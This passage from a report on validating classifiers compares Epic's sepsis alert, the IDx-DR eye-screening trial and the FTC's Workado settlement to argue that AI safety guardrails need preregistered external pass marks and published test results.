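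The deterioration tool performed almost exactly as well in outside studies as Epic had reported, so a buyer couldn't have lowered all of Epic's figures by the same amount. The gap between Epic's figures and outside results is large for the tool that predicts death, partly because two of its three outside studies included only cancer patients. In the third, which covered older adults in general, the AUC was 0.82. In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, Epic said that the review mostly covered first-generation models and that its current sepsis model had since passed an independent test at four health systems.

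All these reviews can include only models that someone tested and wrote about. Patel and colleagues think unfavourable results are less likely to reach a journal, which would make their averages too high. The bias might run the other way for famous products, since a paper about a widely used alert is more interesting if the alert fails. The failure rate is unknown for models that nobody outside the company has tested.

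### The case for testing at every hospital

The Epic case fits well with Van Calster and colleagues' argument that no prediction model is ever permanently validated. Even a careful external test describes a model's performance in one place during one period. Across nine hospitals, the same alert ranged from nearly useless to moderately good. The revised version needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60 percent of cases at Michigan and 37 to do so at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many more patients or get far more false alarms than it expected.

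Some conclude from this that repeated local tests should replace the one-off external test. Each hospital would first run the model silently, calculating scores without showing them to staff, and compare the scores with patients' outcomes. It would then set its own threshold, turn on the alerts if the results were good enough, and repeat the test regularly. Patel and colleagues recommend silent runs and continued monitoring for Epic's tools.

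Small hospitals would struggle to do this. The rule of thumb calls for at least 100 to 200 cases, and Mass General Brigham's two smallest hospitals together recorded 102 under Sepsis-3 in five and a half months. At that rate, a hospital of their size would need nearly a year to reach 100 cases and almost two to reach 200, by which time Epic might have changed the model. Wong and colleagues say that hospitals commonly adopt sepsis tools without testing them.

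Tests also become less reliable once staff can see the alerts. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders help determine whether the patient counts as septic under Sepsis-3. The alert then partly creates the evidence that it was right. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their study. They could not run both versions silently because the hospitals relied on the alerts to care for patients.

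Relying only on local testing would also waste a lot of effort. Hundreds of hospitals were using Epic's alert before 2021. If each had tested it privately, many would have paid to discover the same weakness, and those that couldn't afford a test would have learned nothing. A buyer can use a published external result to decide whether a local test is worth the cost and what to look for in it. External results are therefore still worth publishing, even though the need for local testing is a good reason to treat them cautiously.

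### What Epic could have disclosed

A duty to report known failures would have achieved little before June 2021. According to Healthcare Innovation, Singh's hospital found no independent test of the alert, and there is no evidence that Epic was hiding one. Only a duty to commission an outside test would have exposed the problem earlier.

After June 2021, a disclosure rule would have put 0.63 beside Epic's 0.76 to 0.83. Those figures alone would have been unfair to Epic and of little use to hospitals. Each figure should come with the definition of sepsis, the time after which scores stopped counting, the kind of patients, the threshold and the share of patients who set off an alert. With those details, a hospital could have seen that Epic's figure didn't measure what the hospital needed to know. Epic could also have added Cull and colleagues' 0.83 with the same details.

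Epic said in 2021 that its customers had "complete transparency" into the model. But Nigam Shah, a Stanford professor, helped review the documents that come with widely used clinical models and found them lacking. Most contain little information about long-term reliability or whether the model is useful in practice, according to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI. A later US rule on disclosing validation addressed some of these gaps.

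The vendor's figures for the revised model are still hard to verify. Wong and colleagues give Epic's range as 0.83 to 0.86 and cite a Microsoft Teams meeting with two Epic employees. Dutta and colleagues give it as 0.84 to 0.88. The difference may have a good explanation, but readers can't check either range against a public document. Hospitals now retrain the model, so no hospital uses exactly the version behind Epic's figures. Vendors of models that hospitals retrain should publish the spread of results across their customers, including the worst, and say how much local data each customer used.

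Publishing a failure doesn't take a product out of use. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 organisations were still using the original alert, and 95 were using the revised version.

### How far this applies to guardrails

Guardrail tests have the same problem with labels, and it is probably worse. Doctors can usually establish afterwards whether a patient had sepsis, even if they disagree about when it began, but no later event settles whether a rude joke was harassment. A vendor and an outside tester can therefore disagree in good faith about a guardrail's accuracy, and both should publish the policy they used to label the test items.

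Like Epic's alert, guardrails can also benefit from information that arrives too late. If a tester gives a guardrail whole conversations, including the chatbot's refusals, the guardrail can score well by detecting refusals, but it would be much less useful for screening the user's first message. Testers should publish, with their results, which parts of the conversation the guardrail had been given when it made its classification.

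Hospitals can find missed cases more easily than platforms that use AI safety classifiers. A patient whose sepsis the alert misses usually gets sicker, and the decline appears in the medical record. A harmful message that a guardrail misses may go unnoticed unless someone complains, so to find such messages, a platform has to label a random sample of those it let through.

The biggest difference between guardrails and medical models is deliberate evasion. People rewrite messages to get past a guardrail, and a trick that works can spread in a day, whereas patients don't disguise their symptoms to keep a sepsis score below six. Dutta and colleagues found no decline in the revised sepsis model's performance over five and a half months. An external result for a guardrail may go out of date much sooner, so vendors should date it and repeat the test more often. About a quarter of the radiology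 algorithms did substantially worse in external validation, but that share isn't a safe estimate for guardrails because people try to evade them.

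## The IDx-DR trial and pass marks set before testing

Epic and its critics argued about thresholds, timing and definitions after they had seen the results. A predeclared pass mark fixes those choices before anyone runs the test. One well-documented example comes from the trial of IDx-DR, AI software that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the product in April 2018, based partly on that trial.

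### How the trial worked

Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness, yet fewer than half of patients have their eyes examined as often as doctors recommend. IDx-DR is meant for ordinary clinics, where staff photograph a patient's eyes and the software reports whether there is more than mild disease, without a specialist reading the pictures. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, describe it as the first AI system that the FDA authorised to make a diagnosis on its own.

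IDx, which makes the software, paid for the trial, and the FDA advised on its design. In 2017 the researchers enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary-care sites. The staff who took the photographs had no previous experience of doing so and got four hours of training. A certified photographer then took more detailed images of the same patients, and experts at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded them without knowing the software's result.

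IDx couldn't adjust the software during the trial. An outside contractor locked the software and its threshold beforehand, handled maintenance, and kept the company from accessing the results and images. Nobody analysed any results until the analysis plan was final and the database was closed.

Both the software and the experts produced a result for 819 people. The software detected 173 of the 198 who had more than mild disease, a raw sensitivity of 87.4 percent, and correctly gave a negative result for 556 of the other 621, a raw specificity of 89.5 percent. The published figures differ slightly because they come from a statistical model, which also corrects the specificity because the trial deliberately recruited high-risk patients.

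| | True-positive rate | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Level the trial had to rule out | Below 75% | Below 77.5% |
| Published endpoint | 85% | 82.5% |
| Result | 87.2% | 90.7% |
| 95% confidence interval | 81.8–91.2% | 88.3–92.7% |

### Whether the software had to reach 85 percent

Abràmoff and colleagues say that IDx-DR exceeded its endpoints of 85 and 82.5 percent, and its estimated rates did. But the lower confidence limit for the true-positive rate was 81.8 percent, so the trial didn't establish that the actual rate was above 85 percent.

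The formal test used lower marks, 75 percent for the true-positive rate and 77.5 percent for specificity. The trial would succeed if the researchers could reject both null hypotheses, that each rate was below its mark. Both lower confidence limits were well above these marks. In the statistical plan, 85 and 82.5 percent were the alternative hypotheses, the performance the researchers assumed when calculating how many people to enrol.

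With 198 diseased patients, an observed sensitivity of about 81 percent would have been enough to rule out a true sensitivity of 75 percent. Showing that the true sensitivity was above 85 percent, given the observed 87.4 percent, would have taken more than 700 diseased patients. The FDA's decision summary, reproduced on Innolitics' *IDx-DR* page, says the thresholds reflected "anticipated enrollment numbers" as well as regulatory requirements, so the number of patients IDx expected to recruit helped to decide how demanding the trial was.

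The trial also lacked expert grading for forty people. Abràmoff and colleagues calculated that if the software had been wrong about all of them, the true-positive rate would have fallen to 80.7 percent, with a lower limit of 76.7 percent. Both figures are below the published endpoint but above the level the trial had to rule out. But the published interval looks narrow for a group of this size. A standard calculation puts the lower limit at almost exactly 75 percent, so the trial would have been on the borderline in this worst case.

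The software rejected photographs of another 33 people as too poor to read, and ten of those people had the disease. Counting those ten as missed would lower the raw true-positive rate from 87.4 to 83.2 percent, while counting them as caught would raise it to 88.0 percent. The second count may be fairer because the instructions tell clinics to retest or refer anyone who gets no result. Testers of a guardrail face the same problem when it returns an unreadable reply, and they should decide before testing how to count such replies.

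An almost identical system had caught 97 percent of cases on a laboratory dataset. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop of about ten points partly to the experts grading from better images and partly to a less selective group of patients. IDx-DR still met its pass mark. A company that states a pass mark can report a sizeable drop without conceding that its product failed, which should make it more willing to publish. The FDA also requires the labelling of such devices to give confidence intervals and describe the patients and clinics in the test.

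### What trial registration changed

Registration applies part of this idea to medical trials in general. Before a trial starts, researchers enter its main outcome in a public database, usually ClinicalTrials.gov in the United States. If they then measure ten things and announce whichever one improved, readers can compare it with the registered outcome and see the switch.

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 percent) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8 percent) published from 2000 onward. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publishing them and none of the earlier ones.

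Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular outcome other than their main one. If their researchers had been free to make one of those the main outcome, about half of the later trials could have claimed success, close to the old rate. This is the study's best evidence that registration mattered, because it compares what the same trials could have reported under the two sets of rules.

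Other things also changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin doubt that newer trials faced tougher comparisons, since 60 percent used a placebo before 2000 and 64 percent afterwards. They also doubt that the fall is explained by drug companies' involvement, which would tend to push results the other way. They take more seriously the possibility that ordinary heart care had improved, leaving less for a new treatment to add. The institute had also become more closely involved in running its trials. They say they can't show cause with so few trials and a single dividing date.

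A move to outcomes that are harder to improve explains little of the change. By a count from Kaplan and Irvin's tables, 16 of the 30 earlier trials judged a treatment mainly by a measurement such as blood pressure or artery width, compared with four of the 25 later ones, and such measurements are usually easier to improve than death rates. But among trials that counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events, the number with a benefit still fell from seven of 14 to one of 21.

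The 8 percent figure doesn't describe registered trials in general. *Reporting of statistically significant results at ClinicalTrials.gov* covered completed trials that had posted an effect estimate or a p-value for their main outcome, and 60 percent of them reported a significant result. Registration limits the choice of outcome, but a treatment that works will still pass.

Registration doesn't guarantee an accurate article either. Talebi, Redberg and Ross (2020), in *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications*, compared late-stage trials in leading journals with their registry entries and found at least one discrepancy in 74 percent of the trials. Some of these discrepancies may be trivial. Readers could find them only because they had registry entries to compare with the articles.

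### Trials that never report

Since 2007, US law has required the sponsors of many trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of completion, whether or not the treatment worked. Regulations that took effect in 2017 clarified which trials this covers. In *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre checked all 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019. Sponsors had reported results for 41 percent of them on time and for 64 percent in total. Companies did better than universities and hospitals, and the US government reported 31 percent of its own trials on time.

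Reporting has probably improved since, although the estimates use different methods. In April 2026 the FDA said that 29.6 percent of the trials very likely to fall under the law had no reported results. TranspariMED's *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities*, by a campaign group, cites an independent tracker's figure of 21.5 percent. The comparable figure in 2019 was 36 percent.

The FDA has hardly used its enforcement powers. It can fine a sponsor more than $10,000 a day, or over $3.6 million for a trial that is a year late. FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* counts 232 preliminary warnings since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021. The FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page listed no fines in mid-2026. When campaigners petitioned for fines, the FDA refused but agreed to publish the preliminary warnings, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*.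 In March 2026, the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports that two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, received letters in October.

TranspariMED blames much of this on the wording of the law, which forces FDA staff to search each trial's files to determine whether the law covers that trial. A rule for guardrails would be easier to enforce if public information showed which results each vendor had to report and by when.

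Sponsors do comply when they want something from the regulator. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* examined trials behind approved psychiatric and neurological drugs. Sponsors posted results for 10 percent of the trials before the 2007 law applied, and for all 41 trials afterwards, mostly within 30 days of the drug's approval. Ten of 29 unfavourable trials stayed unpublished before the law applied, compared with none of six afterwards. Six is a small number, but the contrast with the 41 percent is striking. A vendor would have a similar incentive if it had to publish the outcome of its gate before advertising an accuracy figure.

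Declaring a test in advance also seems to be easier than reporting its results. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* covers trials completed between 2014 and 2017. Researchers registered 64 percent of them in advance but posted results for only 29 percent within two years.

### A gate for a guardrail

Suppose a vendor wants to sell a guardrail for English-language chat. Before testing, it files these terms with an outside body:

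1. The test applies to version 2.1 at a threshold of 0.70, and the vendor changes neither until the test is over.
2. The test items come from three named platforms that supplied no training data. The outside body draws them at random from messages sent after the vendor stopped training.
3. People label the items under a published policy without seeing the guardrail's verdicts.
4. On each platform, the lower 95 percent confidence limit of the true-positive rate must reach 80 percent.
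5. On each platform, the upper 95 percent limit of the false-positive rate must be no higher than 5 percent.
6. A missing or unreadable verdict counts as an error.
7. The outside body publishes the results within 60 days, pass or fail, and the vendor shows them wherever it shows its headline metric.

The fourth term avoids the ambiguity of the IDx-DR endpoints by saying that the mark applies to the lower limit. It also rewards larger tests, since the interval narrows as the number of items grows. With the simplest formula, the lower limit is:

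**Lower limit** = p − 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the observed true-positive rate and n is the number of harmful items. Setting the lower limit to 0.80 and solving for n gives:

**n** = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ (p − 0.80)²

For an observed rate of 85 percent, that is 3.84 × 0.1275 ÷ 0.0025, or about 196 harmful items per platform. The number rises steeply as the observed rate approaches the pass mark:

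| Observed true-positive rate | Harmful items needed, simple formula | Harmful items needed, score method |
|---|---|---|
| 82% | 1,418 | 1,537 |
| 83% | 603 | 683 |
| 85% | 196 | 246 |
| 90% | 35 | 62 |

The last column uses the score method (the Wilson interval), which is more reliable for small samples. With 196 items, a guardrail whose true rate is exactly 80 percent would pass about 4 percent of the time under the simple formula, instead of the intended 2.5 percent. The terms should name the method, because otherwise the vendor could choose the more lenient one after testing.

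A sensible vendor would collect many more than 196 items. With only 196, a guardrail whose true rate is 85 percent would fail about half the time, because its observed rate would fall below 85 percent. With three platforms, it would pass all three tests only about one time in eight. Around 420 items per platform would give it a four-in-five chance of passing any one test, and around 640 would give it about the same chance of passing all three. The IDx-DR researchers did a similar calculation, planning for at least 85 percent power, meaning an 85 percent chance of passing if the software was as good as they assumed.

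Most of the expense is in labelling. If 7 percent of messages are harmful, as in ToxicChat, people would have to read about 9,100 random messages to find 640 harmful ones. A vendor could find them faster by screening messages with another classifier first, but it would then collect mostly those that are easy for classifiers to detect. The IDx-DR trial faced a related problem when it ran short of patients with the disease and began recruiting people with poorly controlled blood sugar. Its plan had allowed for this and specified in advance how to correct for it.

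The formulas also assume that the items are independent. A hundred abusive messages from one user provide far less information than a hundred from different users, so the sample should include at most one message per user, or the analysis should account for the grouping by user. The FDA's rules for devices like IDx-DR have a similar requirement for repeated samples from one patient.

### A sample report

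The following hypothetical report uses the guardrail and internal result from the earlier example. The platform where the guardrail did badly is now the social network.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Product | Version 2.1, threshold 0.70, English text |
| Terms filed | 1 September 2026 |
| Test run | 12 October 2026, on messages from September 2026 |
| Labels | Two people per message, under the published policy; a third settled disagreements |
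| Missing or unreadable verdicts | 4 of 6,000 external items, counted as errors |
| Earlier attempts | Version 2.0 failed in March 2026 |
| Outcome | Failed on two platforms of three |

| | Internal test | Social network | Game chat | Customer support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful items flagged | 950 of 1,000 | 600 of 1,000 | 860 of 1,000 | 820 of 1,000 |
| True-positive rate (95% interval) | 95% (93.6–96.4) | 60% (57.0–63.0) | 86% (83.8–88.2) | 82% (79.6–84.4) |
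| Harmless items flagged | 20 of 1,000 | 80 of 1,000 | 30 of 1,000 | 24 of 1,000 |
| False-positive rate (95% interval) | 2% (1.1–2.9) | 8% (6.3–9.7) | 3% (1.9–4.1) | 2.4% (1.5–3.3) |
| Result | Not part of the gate | Fail | Pass | Fail |

The guardrail fails on customer support by less than half a percentage point, even though the observed rate is above 80 percent. A company that runs a support desk might reasonably buy it anyway. It would learn much less from the word "failed" alone, or from the average true-positive rate across the three platforms, which is 76 percent and doesn't describe any of them well. A fuller report would also split the misses by type of harm.

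If the vendor repairs the guardrail, it can test the new version on fresh messages and add a column for the results. The old columns should stay until the vendor withdraws the old version.

### Gates in AI evaluation

None of the four guardrail makers compared earlier published a pass mark with its figures. The clearest recent examples in AI of pass marks set before testing come from research papers, several of which report failing their own tests.

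*Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) reports three rounds of tests on whether language models give stable readings when researchers use them as measuring instruments. All three rounds missed their pass marks. In one round, two other measures of the same data would have shown 95 and 98.6 percent agreement, but the researchers had ruled out in their plan using either to decide whether the round passed. They kept every failed record in the count and didn't rerun any.

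*Located but Not Releasable* (2026) archived its criteria with a digital fingerprint before data collection, so that any later edit would show. All three gates failed. In the gate for out-of-distribution data, the worst AUC was 0.366, which is worse than guessing.

Some researchers also limit in advance what they can say about a result. For *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026), they fixed the sentences they could write under each outcome before the test. They also checked whether the test had run properly before checking whether it had passed. A guardrail gate needs the same order, because otherwise a vendor that dislikes a result could declare the run faulty. The plan for *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) stated beforehand that one kind of null result would be publishable. The study's records show that the researchers saved the rules for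 one series 18 seconds before the run began, which proves the rules came first but left outsiders no time to object to them.

These researchers had less to lose than a vendor, because they could publish a failure as a finding, whereas a vendor whose product fails may lose sales. They also enforced their own rules, while IDx had to hand its software to a contractor.

### Easy targets, old test sets and frequent updates

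A vendor that sets its own pass criteria can choose a low mark or platforms that favour its classifier. The IDx-DR trial shows that this worry is realistic even with a regulator involved, since the trial had to rule out a level of 75 percent, ten points below the figure that the paper emphasises. There was still a case for 75 percent, because eye doctors caught 33, 34 and 73 percent of cases by the same standard in three earlier studies that Abràmoff and colleagues cite. A guardrail's pass mark could likewise be based on how the best rival or the vendor's previous version performs on the same messages. Customers or a regulator could choose the platforms. Because the vendor has to publish the rates as well as whether the classifier passed, a buyer who thinks 80 percent is too low can apply a stricter mark.

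A vendor could also keep testing new versions until one passes. A guardrail whose true rate is exactly 80 percent should pass on one platform only 2.5 percent of the time. But if a vendor tested 27 such versions, each on fresh messages, the chance that at least one would pass is about 50 percent. The sample report therefore lists earlier attempts, and the vendor has to file its terms before each attempt.

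Test sets lose their value once vendors have seen them. The FDA cleared a later version of IDx-DR in 2022 after a retest on 850 people from the original trial, according to Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* page. The true-positive rate was 87.69 percent, against 87.37 for the old version, and a change in one patient's result would have moved the rate by more than that difference. Reusing the old images allows a fair comparison between versions only if the maker kept them out of development, and it can't show how the software handles newer cameras or different patients. To keep the material fresh, the gate above specifies the platforms and the sampling method, but not the messages. The outside body, which could be a public one, would draw a new sample for each round and keep it secret until the test was over.

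Updates are the hardest problem because a vendor may release a new version every few weeks, and a threshold that worked before an update can fail after it. The FDA requires a protocol that specifies how large a change must be before the maker has to return to the agency. The 2022 version of IDx-DR needed only the retest on old participants. When the maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, moved to a cheaper handheld camera that takes one picture per eye, it ran a new study at eight primary-care sites. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* calls that study preregistered, but the dates it gives show that enrolment began on 3 March 2023, before registration on 29 March. It is possible that nobody had seen any results by then, but an outside body should still check that the vendor filed its terms before the test began.

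Guardrail vendors could divide updates in the same way. For a small change, the outside body could rerun the sealed messages from the last round, which is quick because people have already labelled them. A new language, content policy or underlying model would need fresh messages. Until those results arrived, the vendor could keep showing the old report, with the version it applies to and a note that the current version hasn't completed external testing.

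Medical companies have repeated this kind of testing. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three prospective trials of a rival eye-screening system on more than 1,200 patients. Labelling messages to test a guardrail is quicker than running trials like these. Because evasion tricks spread quickly, a guardrail's report may need to expire after a short period, perhaps six months, even if the vendor never updates the guardrail.

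## The US case against Workado's 98 percent claim

IDx had to satisfy a regulator before it could sell its software, but a guardrail vendor in the United States can advertise first, and the government may challenge the claim later. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, brought such a challenge against Workado, an Arizona company that sold a tool for spotting AI-written text. Like a safety classifier, the tool sorts text into two groups, though it looks for machine authorship instead of harm. Its advertised accuracy came from a test on a different kind of text than its customers submitted.

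### What Workado sold and what the tests had found

Workado, then called Content at Scale, marketed its AI Content Detector mainly to advertisers, marketers and students, according to the FTC's *Complaint*. It offered limited use for free and, from September 2023 to August 2024, also sold unlimited use for $49 a month. Workado claimed on its website that the detector was 98 or 98.3 percent accurate on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard, and that it had been trained on blog posts, Wikipedia and essays.

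Students in Norway, not Workado, built the model behind the detector. They made it for an undergraduate thesis and posted it on Hugging Face, where anyone could download it. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. The training data included no blog posts or Wikipedia articles, and no text from Bard, Claude or GPT-4.

The students also tested the model on academic text, non-academic text and a mixture, and published the results. Workado ran no tests on marketing copy and relied only on the academic result. A model card by Sivesind and Winje, in *Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models*, gives more detail on that result, and the complaint gives two figures for non-academic text:

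| Text tested | Accuracy | AI text caught | Human text wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research abstracts | 98.2% | 99.7% | about 3% |
| Non-academic text | 74.5% at best | 53.2% | about 4% |

The last column is calculated from the other published figures. For non-academic text, the calculation assumes that both figures come from the same test and that half the items were AI-written. If so, the detector wrongly flagged human writing about as often as before, and nearly all the drop came from AI text it missed.

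The FTC described the results less carefully when it announced the case. It said that "independent testing" had found 53 percent accuracy on general-purpose content, and an official said the product "did no better than a coin toss". The 53 percent is a true-positive rate, and the testers, though independent of Workado, had built the model themselves. A coin toss would also flag half of all human writing. The comparison is fair for marketers who wanted to know whether their AI-written copy would be detected, because they submitted only AI-written text. It is a poor guide for teachers worried about accusing honest students, because they need the false-positive rate. The complaint mentions wrongly accused students but doesn't give that rate.

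In this report's terms, the students who made the model had published both an internal test and a failed external validation, but Workado, which sold it, advertised only the internal test.

### The legal test

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. The single charge in the complaint against Workado is that the 98 percent claim was false or misleading, or that Workado lacked the evidence for it when it made the claim. The FTC therefore didn't have to prove that the detector was less than 98 percent accurate. Under a 1984 policy, an advertiser needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before publishing it, and a favourable test afterwards doesn't excuse the earlier claim. How much evidence the advertiser needs depends on factors such as the product, the harm a false claim could do and the cost of testing.

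Workado based its 98 percent figure on a test, but the FTC objected that the test didn't match the claim. Workado advertised accuracy on marketing copy from several chatbots, while the test used research abstracts from one. The FTC's objection comes close to requiring external validation from anyone who sells a classifier for material unlike its training data.

The guardrail vendor in the earlier example could face the same objection if it advertised 96.5 percent accuracy to social networks with no further explanation, knowing that accuracy on one social network was 76 percent. The FTC could argue that a social network would take 96.5 percent as a prediction for its own posts, and that the vendor had no evidence for that prediction.

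The case ended in a settlement in which Workado neither admitted nor denied the allegations, so other companies can't be sure how far the reasoning extends. No court examined the figures or decided how much testing would have been enough. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, says the standards of evidence for claims about AI are still developing but will probably require information about how a company trained and tested its model.

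### What the order requires

The FTC proposed the order in April 2025 and finalized it on 21 August, after inviting public comments. Provision I of the FTC's *Decision and Order* prohibits Workado from making any claim about how well its AI detectors work unless the claim isn't misleading and the company has competent and reliable evidence for it. This evidence must come from tests or research that qualified people have conducted and evaluated objectively, using methods accepted in their profession. It must also be sufficient when considered alongside all other relevant and reliable evidence, so Workado can't rely on a test with favorable results while ignoring several with unfavorable ones.

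Workado must have this evidence every time it repeats a claim. CyberScoop's *Workado settles with FTC over allegations it inflated its AI detectors’ capabilities* interprets this as requiring the company to rerun its tests and update the software each time. The order doesn't go that far, but it does require timely evidence. A detector tested only on text from 2023 chatbots would have trouble meeting that condition today, as would a guardrail last tested before a major update.

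Provision II requires Workado to keep the records behind any evidence it relies on. These include the test data and documents on where the data came from, how many items belonged to each class, how the company avoided overlap between training and test data, and why the data suited the product's expected uses. They also include preliminary analyses, such as tables of right and wrong answers for each class. A buyer could use these records to answer most of the questions raised so far about guardrail tests, but Workado has to give them only to the FTC, and only on request.

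The FTC's account of Provision III doesn't match the order. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025), published in the Federal Register that May, says Provision III requires Workado to post a statement on its web pages describing the evidence for its claims, no later than a day after making them. Provision III instead requires an e-mail to customers in both the final order and the version proposed that April, the FTC's *Decision and Order* (2025). Neither version requires a web statement. Provision I still refers to a provision titled "Public Statement Regarding Competent and Reliable Evidence", which suggests that someone deleted that provision from an earlier draft and missed the cross-reference.

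The order's text takes precedence over the analysis, which states that it isn't an official interpretation. Under the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, no outside interpretation can change the order's terms, so Workado doesn't have to publish its supporting evidence.

Even the missing provision, as the FTC described it, would have covered only evidence that supported a claim. If Workado had advertised 98.3 percent accuracy on research abstracts, it would have had to describe the test on abstracts. It wouldn't have had to mention the 74.5 percent figure unless leaving it out made the claim misleading.

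For five years after Workado last makes a claim, Provision VI of the order requires it to keep every test, study or complaint in its possession that contradicts the claim or casts doubt on it. The FTC can require Workado to produce these records within ten days, but customers have no right to see them.

The e-mail to customers, which the FTC wrote, also leaves out both test results, 53.2 and 74.5 percent. It says that Workado claimed 98 percent accuracy, that the FTC says the company lacked proof, and that Workado has stopped making the claim. Only people who subscribed to the detector get the e-mail, so it doesn't reach free users or people whose writing the detector misjudged.

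Workado paid no money under the settlement. If it breaks the order, it could face a civil penalty of up to $53,088 for each violation. The order lasts 20 years but applies only to products that detect AI-generated or AI-altered content, so it wouldn't cover a hate speech guardrail if Workado started selling one.

### Requests for independent tests

Two groups asked the FTC for stricter terms. The privacy group EPIC (2025), which is unrelated to Epic Systems, wanted Workado to have its software independently tested before making any marketing claim, because ordinary customers can't check its accuracy. The Center for AI and Digital Policy also asked for independent testing, and wanted Workado to be required to disclose the effectiveness of any detector on its website.

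The FTC declined both requests in letters dated 22 August 2025, saying that a company's evidence could include independent tests and that the order already adequately addressed the conduct in the complaint. This answer is reasonable if the aim is to stop Workado from repeating its claim, but it does little for a customer comparing several detectors, who would need figures from all of them.

In its letter, EPIC mistook the AUCs of Epic's sepsis alert for accuracy, as Tech Brew did. A rule that required vendors to publish a figure but not to name the metric would make such mistakes more likely.

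### Evolv, IntelliVision and Pieces

Three other settlements from late 2024 used similar reasoning. Two came from the FTC and the third from the state of Texas.

Evolv Technologies makes AI scanners that screen people for weapons, including in more than 800 schools. The FTC alleged that Evolv had falsely advertised that the scanners would detect all weapons and ignore harmless belongings. In October 2022, a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that was then used to stab a student. School officials made the system more sensitive, which led to what the FTC called "a 50% false alarm rate". This could mean either that half of the alarms were false or that half of harmless visitors set off an alarm.

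Evolv had also published test results selectively. NBC 5 Chicago found that in 2022 the company released a 25-page report from a university sports-security centre in which the scanner did fairly well. The company withheld a 52-page report on the same product, which became public only after someone mistakenly released it in response to a records request.

The court order, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), bars Evolv from making misleading claims about its tests or their results, but doesn't require Evolv to publish them. Some schools could cancel their contracts, but not those that had tried the scanners for at least 30 days before buying. The order gives no reason for excluding those schools. Presumably the FTC thought they had already had a chance to see the scanners' faults, which fits the argument that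 buyers should run local tests.

IntelliVision advertised its facial-recognition software as having "zero gender or racial bias" and one of the highest accuracy rates on the market. The FTC alleged that the company had no evidence for either claim. Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC* reports that test results from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology undermined the claims, and that the company had trained its software on images of about 100,000 people, not the millions it advertised. The order lets IntelliVision claim a lack of bias only if competent and reliable testing supports the claim, according to Bloomberg Government's *FTC Order Prohibits Facial Recognition Tech’s Unbacked Claims* (2024).

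The Texas settlement requires more disclosure. Pieces Technologies sells AI that summarises patients' records and drafts clinical notes for hospitals. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, which the Texas attorney general considered probably inaccurate (Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*). Pieces must now either explain what any such metric means and how it calculated the figure, or hire an independent auditor (Healthcare IT News' *Texas AG settles with clinical genAI company*). It must also tell customers about known limitations and harmful uses. A guardrail vendor under the same terms would find it hard to withhold, at least from its own customers, the fact that its product had failed an external test it knew about.

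Pieces denies wrongdoing and told HIPAA Journal that it had reported its hallucination rate accurately. The agreement lasts five years, but Texas can end it after one year if the company asks.

### What this leaves out

According to the complaint, Workado made the 98 percent claims from at least November 2022 to June 2024. The FTC announced the case ten months after the claims stopped, and by then Workado had also stopped selling the subscription. The e-mail to subscribers could warn them about a product they might still be using, but it came too late to help them decide whether to buy it.

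The FTC also has to find each case. It could compare Workado's claim with results that the students had posted online, and IntelliVision's with a government agency's tests. A stabbing and a mistaken release of documents had exposed Evolv's failures. Guardrail vendors often hold the only copy of an unfavourable result, and a message that a guardrail misses rarely makes the news. The FTC can demand a company's records during an investigation, but it needs a reason to start one. Publishing external results would therefore help the FTC enforce existing law as well as inform buyers.

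A narrow claim can avoid the problem. If Workado had advertised "98.3 percent accuracy at telling human research abstracts from ChatGPT's", the claim would have matched its evidence. The FTC could still object if the surrounding page led marketers to expect the same accuracy on their own copy, because the law covers what an advertisement implies as well as what it states. But a vendor that clearly describes its test set, as Meta does for Llama Guard 4, is probably safe without publishing any outside result. A vendor that publishes no figures, as on the developer page for Prompt Guard 2, has no accuracy claim to defend, so strict enforcement could encourage vendors to publish less.

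The FTC can also set aside its own orders, as it did in December 2025 with its 2024 order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. It concluded that the original complaint hadn't established a violation and that the order placed an undue burden on AI innovation. The decision doesn't directly weaken the rule on accuracy claims, because the Rytr case was about how customers might misuse a tool, while Workado's was about the company's own advertising. The same Republican-led FTC approved the Workado order 3–0.

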